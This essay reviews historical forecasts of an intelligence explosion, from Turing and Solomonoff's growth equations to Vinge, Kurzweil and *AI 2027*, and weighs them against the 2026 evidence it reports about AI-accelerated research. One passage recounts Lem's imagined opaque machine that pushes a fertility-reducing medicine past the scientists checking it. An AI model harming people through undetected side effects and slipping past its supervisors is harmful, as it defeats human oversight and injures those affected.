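Alan Turing (1951) expected a much quicker change in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes his view that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing's machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He attributed their rapid improvement to learning and conversation, not to machines designing better machines. He gave no date in that passage for the machines taking control.

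The famous early use of "singularity" is even vaguer. Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, devoted one sentence to a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in human life. The sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines or give a date. Ulam also recorded that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but the disaster von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

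Stanisław Lem's *Summa Technologiae*, published in Polish in 1964, discussed machines that could regulate a factory or a whole economy by learning from their mistakes. Nobody, including the designer, would know such a machine's algorithm. In one example, a machine meant to protect living standards promotes a medicine against tooth decay because its use correlates with slower population growth. The machine hasn't detected that the medicine reduces fertility when combined with a treatment for baldness, and neither have the scientists who check it. Lem foresaw the difficulty of supervising learned systems well. He also raised the possibility of machines that create new technology, but said he only wanted to pose the problem.

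### Good's date and Solomonoff's equations

According to Muehlhauser, Good described the intelligence explosion in 1959. In his better-known 1965 paper, Good added a timeline. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, and today's leading AI systems are large neural networks. He also believed that its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and much of his paper is a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning and memories. But engineers improved today's systems mainly through experiments with algorithms, data and computing, without first working out how the brain stores meaning.

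Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, came closest among the older writers to describing what companies are now doing. He listed milestones that included a general theory of problem solving, a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and a machine that could read almost any English text. The next milestone was a machine with roughly human ability in certain fields, and he wanted those fields to include computer science.

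The rapid change would come from copying. Training the first such machine would cost a great deal, but transferring its memory to another would cost very little. Solomonoff thought people could build ten thousand copies within about ten years, which would roughly equal the whole community of computer scientists. He described how growth would continue with two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

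Here c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and starts at 1. R is yearly spending on AI computers, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. The first equation describes how cheaper computers add more machine researchers, and the second describes how more researchers make the cost of computing fall faster. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of the original size would halve the cost of computing every four years.

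If the first year's spending buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community, c reaches infinity after about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop working, but he thought the community could well grow a hundredfold in that time. He guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. At the rate of improvement he assumed, ten thousand such machines would cost 100 million dollars in about 2025, so the 11 years would end in about 2036.

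He was much less certain about the software. He thought the general theory of problem solving, which he called the most critical bottleneck, might take 1 to 50 years. The transcriber of the online edition adds up all his intervals and gets a date between 2022 and 2076 for the last milestone.

Solomonoff's equations assume that new ideas don't get harder to find (λ = 1 and β = 0 in the notation of later models), which Bloom and colleagues' findings on chip research contradict. In his model, machines speed up progress mainly by making hardware cheaper, whereas the acceleration at Anthropic seems to come mostly from better software. Language models also learned to read English and help with AI research before anyone had produced the general theory he was waiting for.

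### From Vinge to *AI 2027*

In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range he based on the steady improvement of hardware. He gave precise years because AI enthusiasts had been promising for thirty years that results would come within thirty years. He considered intelligence amplification the easier route, but pure AI has so far advanced much faster.

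In 2001, Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", an AI designed from the start to understand, modify and improve itself. His institute hoped to build one, and its best guess was that the system would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, as Ben Garfinkel recalled in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). No seed AI had done so by 2020, and the closest things today are small experiments such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites an agent's code but leaves its language model unchanged.

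In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation, and that the singularity would come in 2045. Neither date has arrived. He also thought that the best way to build machine intelligence was to copy the brain's methods, and that brain scanning would yield an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing the collection of biological data with biological insight. Simulations of the roundworm are still incomplete, which supports Linden's objection.

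*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Lifland and two colleagues, describes a fictional company that uses many copies of its own AI to speed up its research. The AI takes over coding in March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was 2028.

In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. They were grading their own work using measures they chose, though the 65% result shows little sign of bias in their favor. METR's findings in November then put AI's effect on research ahead of the scenario, which is a reason not to treat either grade as final.

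| Text | Expected trigger | Mechanism | Date | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Steadily improving machinery | People select the most useful machines | "In the course of ages" | Too vague to test |
| Turing, 1951 | Machines that think | Machines learn and talk to one another | None | AI agents cooperate, but people still direct research |
| Ulam on von Neumann, 1958 | Technology in general | Ever faster progress | None | Too vague to test |
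| Lem, 1964 | No single trigger | Machines learn in ways nobody can follow | None | Right about opacity, no prediction of a runaway |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | The machine designs better machines | By 2000 | Date missed |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Machine computer scientists | Thousands of copies make computing cheaper | 2022–2076 | Range still open, copying largely right |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence by any of four routes | Each new intelligence creates the next one faster | 2005–2030 | Range still open |
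| Yudkowsky, 2001 | A seed AI | The program rewrites itself | 2005–2020 | Date missed, mechanism seen only on a small scale |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | AI modelled on the brain | Computing grows exponentially and people merge with machines | 2045 | Date still open, brain models behind schedule |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI that automates coding, then AI research | Copies of a company's AI speed up its research | 2027 | Ahead on research speed, behind on real tasks |

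### What most of the early texts left out

Good and Yudkowsky pictured a machine that improves machines more or less by itself. At Anthropic, the process of improvement involves the whole company, and no single part could keep it going alone. Researchers choose goals, agents write code and run experiments, data centres train the next model, and revenue and investors pay for the chips.

A program could in principle rewrite itself many times in a day, while a company has to wait for experiments and training runs. A company also gives outsiders more to watch, such as spending, staff numbers and data centre construction. But the most important evidence is in private records, and an early writer who imagined one remarkable machine had no reason to consider whether a company would publish its benchmark scores.

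Earlier writers also said little about a long period in which AI helps with research it can't yet lead, as is now happening at Anthropic. Good's argument starts with a machine already better than people at everything. Engelbart's plan for programmers to improve their own tools came closer to describing this period, although he did not predict an intelligence explosion.

Several writers, including Good and Kurzweil, expected knowledge of the brain to come first, and Hanson's scenario of emulated workers depended on it. That could have happened. It would have been hard to show that brain emulation was the less promising route before about 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by large margins.

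### How many people expected it

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list earlier discussions of an intelligence explosion and its consequences. They name only five authors before Vinge's 1993 paper: Turing, Good, von Neumann, Marvin Minsky and Solomonoff. The list isn't complete, since Vinge cites several others, but five authors in more than forty years suggests the view wasn't common.

Some of these works had few readers. According to *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, Lem complained thirty years later that his book "sank with little trace". A complete English translation took about half a century to appear, and Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* calls the book forgotten. The idea reached more people through fiction. Vinge reported that science fiction writers, who had once set their most extravagant stories millions of years ahead, now found that their careful extrapolations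 led to an unknowable future quite soon.

Leading AI researchers knew of the idea of an intelligence explosion by 2009 and mostly doubted it. That year, a panel of the field's main American association, led by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, reported "overall skepticism" about it. Surveys since 2016 have found AI researchers about evenly divided on whether the feedback argument is right.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves gave the best-known reply to Kurzweil in their 2011 article "The Singularity Isn't Near". They argued that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more they find they still have to explain, a problem they called the "complexity brake". They thought smarter software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition, so a singularity by 2045 was unlikely. They were right that neuroscience would advance slowly, but wrong to assume, as Kurzweil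 did, that progress in AI depended on it. It is too early to judge their prediction about 2045.

Some futurists, science fiction readers and people worried about AI safety therefore shared this expectation, but until recently only a minority of the people building AI did.

### Why old predictions look better afterwards

Anyone who searches the past for people who predicted an event will find some. In a 1975 study of hindsight bias, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who didn't know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at about 34%, while those he had told that the British won put it at 57% based on the same description. A reader who knows about Anthropic's AI agents may likewise see a prediction of them in Butler's letter, which was about steam engines.

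Survivorship bias affects which texts people still read. Good's 1965 paper is famous partly because later events made it interesting. That same year, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and his prediction is now cited mainly as a warning about overconfidence. Writers who expected nothing unusual to happen often left no prediction.

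Dates are especially easy to predict correctly by luck. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a model in which population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. By coincidence, that was eight days after METR published its findings on Anthropic.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012) used a collection that included 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, in an attempt to avoid hand-picking examples. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the decade in which the prediction was made, and predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like newer ones. If 95 guesses were spread evenly over a century, nine or ten would fall within five years of the right answer by chance.

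Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were no different from other people's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced that result to a mistake in how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The study still gives good reason to distrust predicted dates, but it provides little evidence about whether experts know more than others. It also covers predictions of human-level AI, so it doesn't test what people thought would trigger an intelligence explosion.

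A detailed mechanism is harder to get right by chance than a date, so Solomonoff's argument that cheap copies of a machine computer scientist would enlarge the research workforce is better evidence of foresight than Vinge's 25-year range, even if superhuman AI arrives before 2030. Luck could still have played some part, because writers have proposed at least six triggers and one was likely to look right.

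### Vinge's signs

Vinge thought people could see the singularity approaching but saw a limit to predicting life after it. In a 2005 talk, he put that limit more mildly, saying that what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable".

In 1993, Vinge wrote that one sign of an approaching singularity would be automation replacing higher and higher levels of work, until technological unemployment became real. This replacement has begun in some places. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. But most of the executives in a large survey that year said AI had not affected employment at their firms, so technological unemployment has not clearly happened. Vinge also expected radical ideas to spread faster and soon become commonplace, which is harder to measure.

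He also described signs that the singularity was not coming. One was that hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work it required. In 2005 he added that large software projects would fail and demand for hardware would fall behind what the industry could supply. None of this has stopped progress. Computing per dollar is still improving, and AI companies want more chips than ever.

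Vinge's signs are useful only if they would look different without an intelligence explosion. AI could automate office work without ever speeding up its own development, and human designers improved chips for decades. METR's measure of how much faster AI progress has become is a more direct sign that AI is speeding up its own development, and Vinge's list included nothing like it.

He also doubted that anyone would recognize the decisive moment. He wrote that the triggering event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, who might think they were just adjusting some parameters. In 2005 he added that if the change took years, people might still be arguing about exactly when it began and ended.

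### Whether anyone would sound an alarm

In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no event before the arrival of advanced AI would make everyone agree that it was near. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, compared with a tenth of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

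In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't expect experts to give a clear signal that such AI was near, because even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was probably impossible, three years before he produced one.

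METR's report is the closest thing to an alarm so far. It led several forecasters to move their predicted dates years earlier, which counts against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's argument. But Ord and Naam still interpret the evidence more cautiously, and outsiders can't see most of the data that would help settle the disagreement. Before the report, in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said companies should pace frontier development, but METR found no sign of a slowdown at Anthropic in October.

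Anthropic had tried to define an alarm in advance by setting a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. A written threshold may not be enough, however. Anthropic and METR used nearly the same definition but lacked a shared, up-to-date measurement, and they disagreed over how close Anthropic had come to the threshold by August.

### Foreseeable, foreseen and prepared for

An event is foreseeable if the evidence available at the time was enough to predict it. By that standard, an AI-driven research loop was foreseeable as a serious possibility by 1985, because Solomonoff described much of it using public facts and two short equations. He could not have known that AI would win out over brain emulation, or that anyone would solve the software problem by the 2020s.

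A few people predicted the loop in writing, and what followed broadly matched their predictions. Some of those who took them seriously founded or joined AI companies, so the predictions may have helped bring the loop about.

Preparation requires someone to act on the warning. Anthropic's policy tied some safeguards to its threshold, so a late measurement could delay them. Solomonoff had already doubted that more warning would be enough. He wrote that people had still not done very well at deciding how best to use nuclear energy, despite having many years to consider it.
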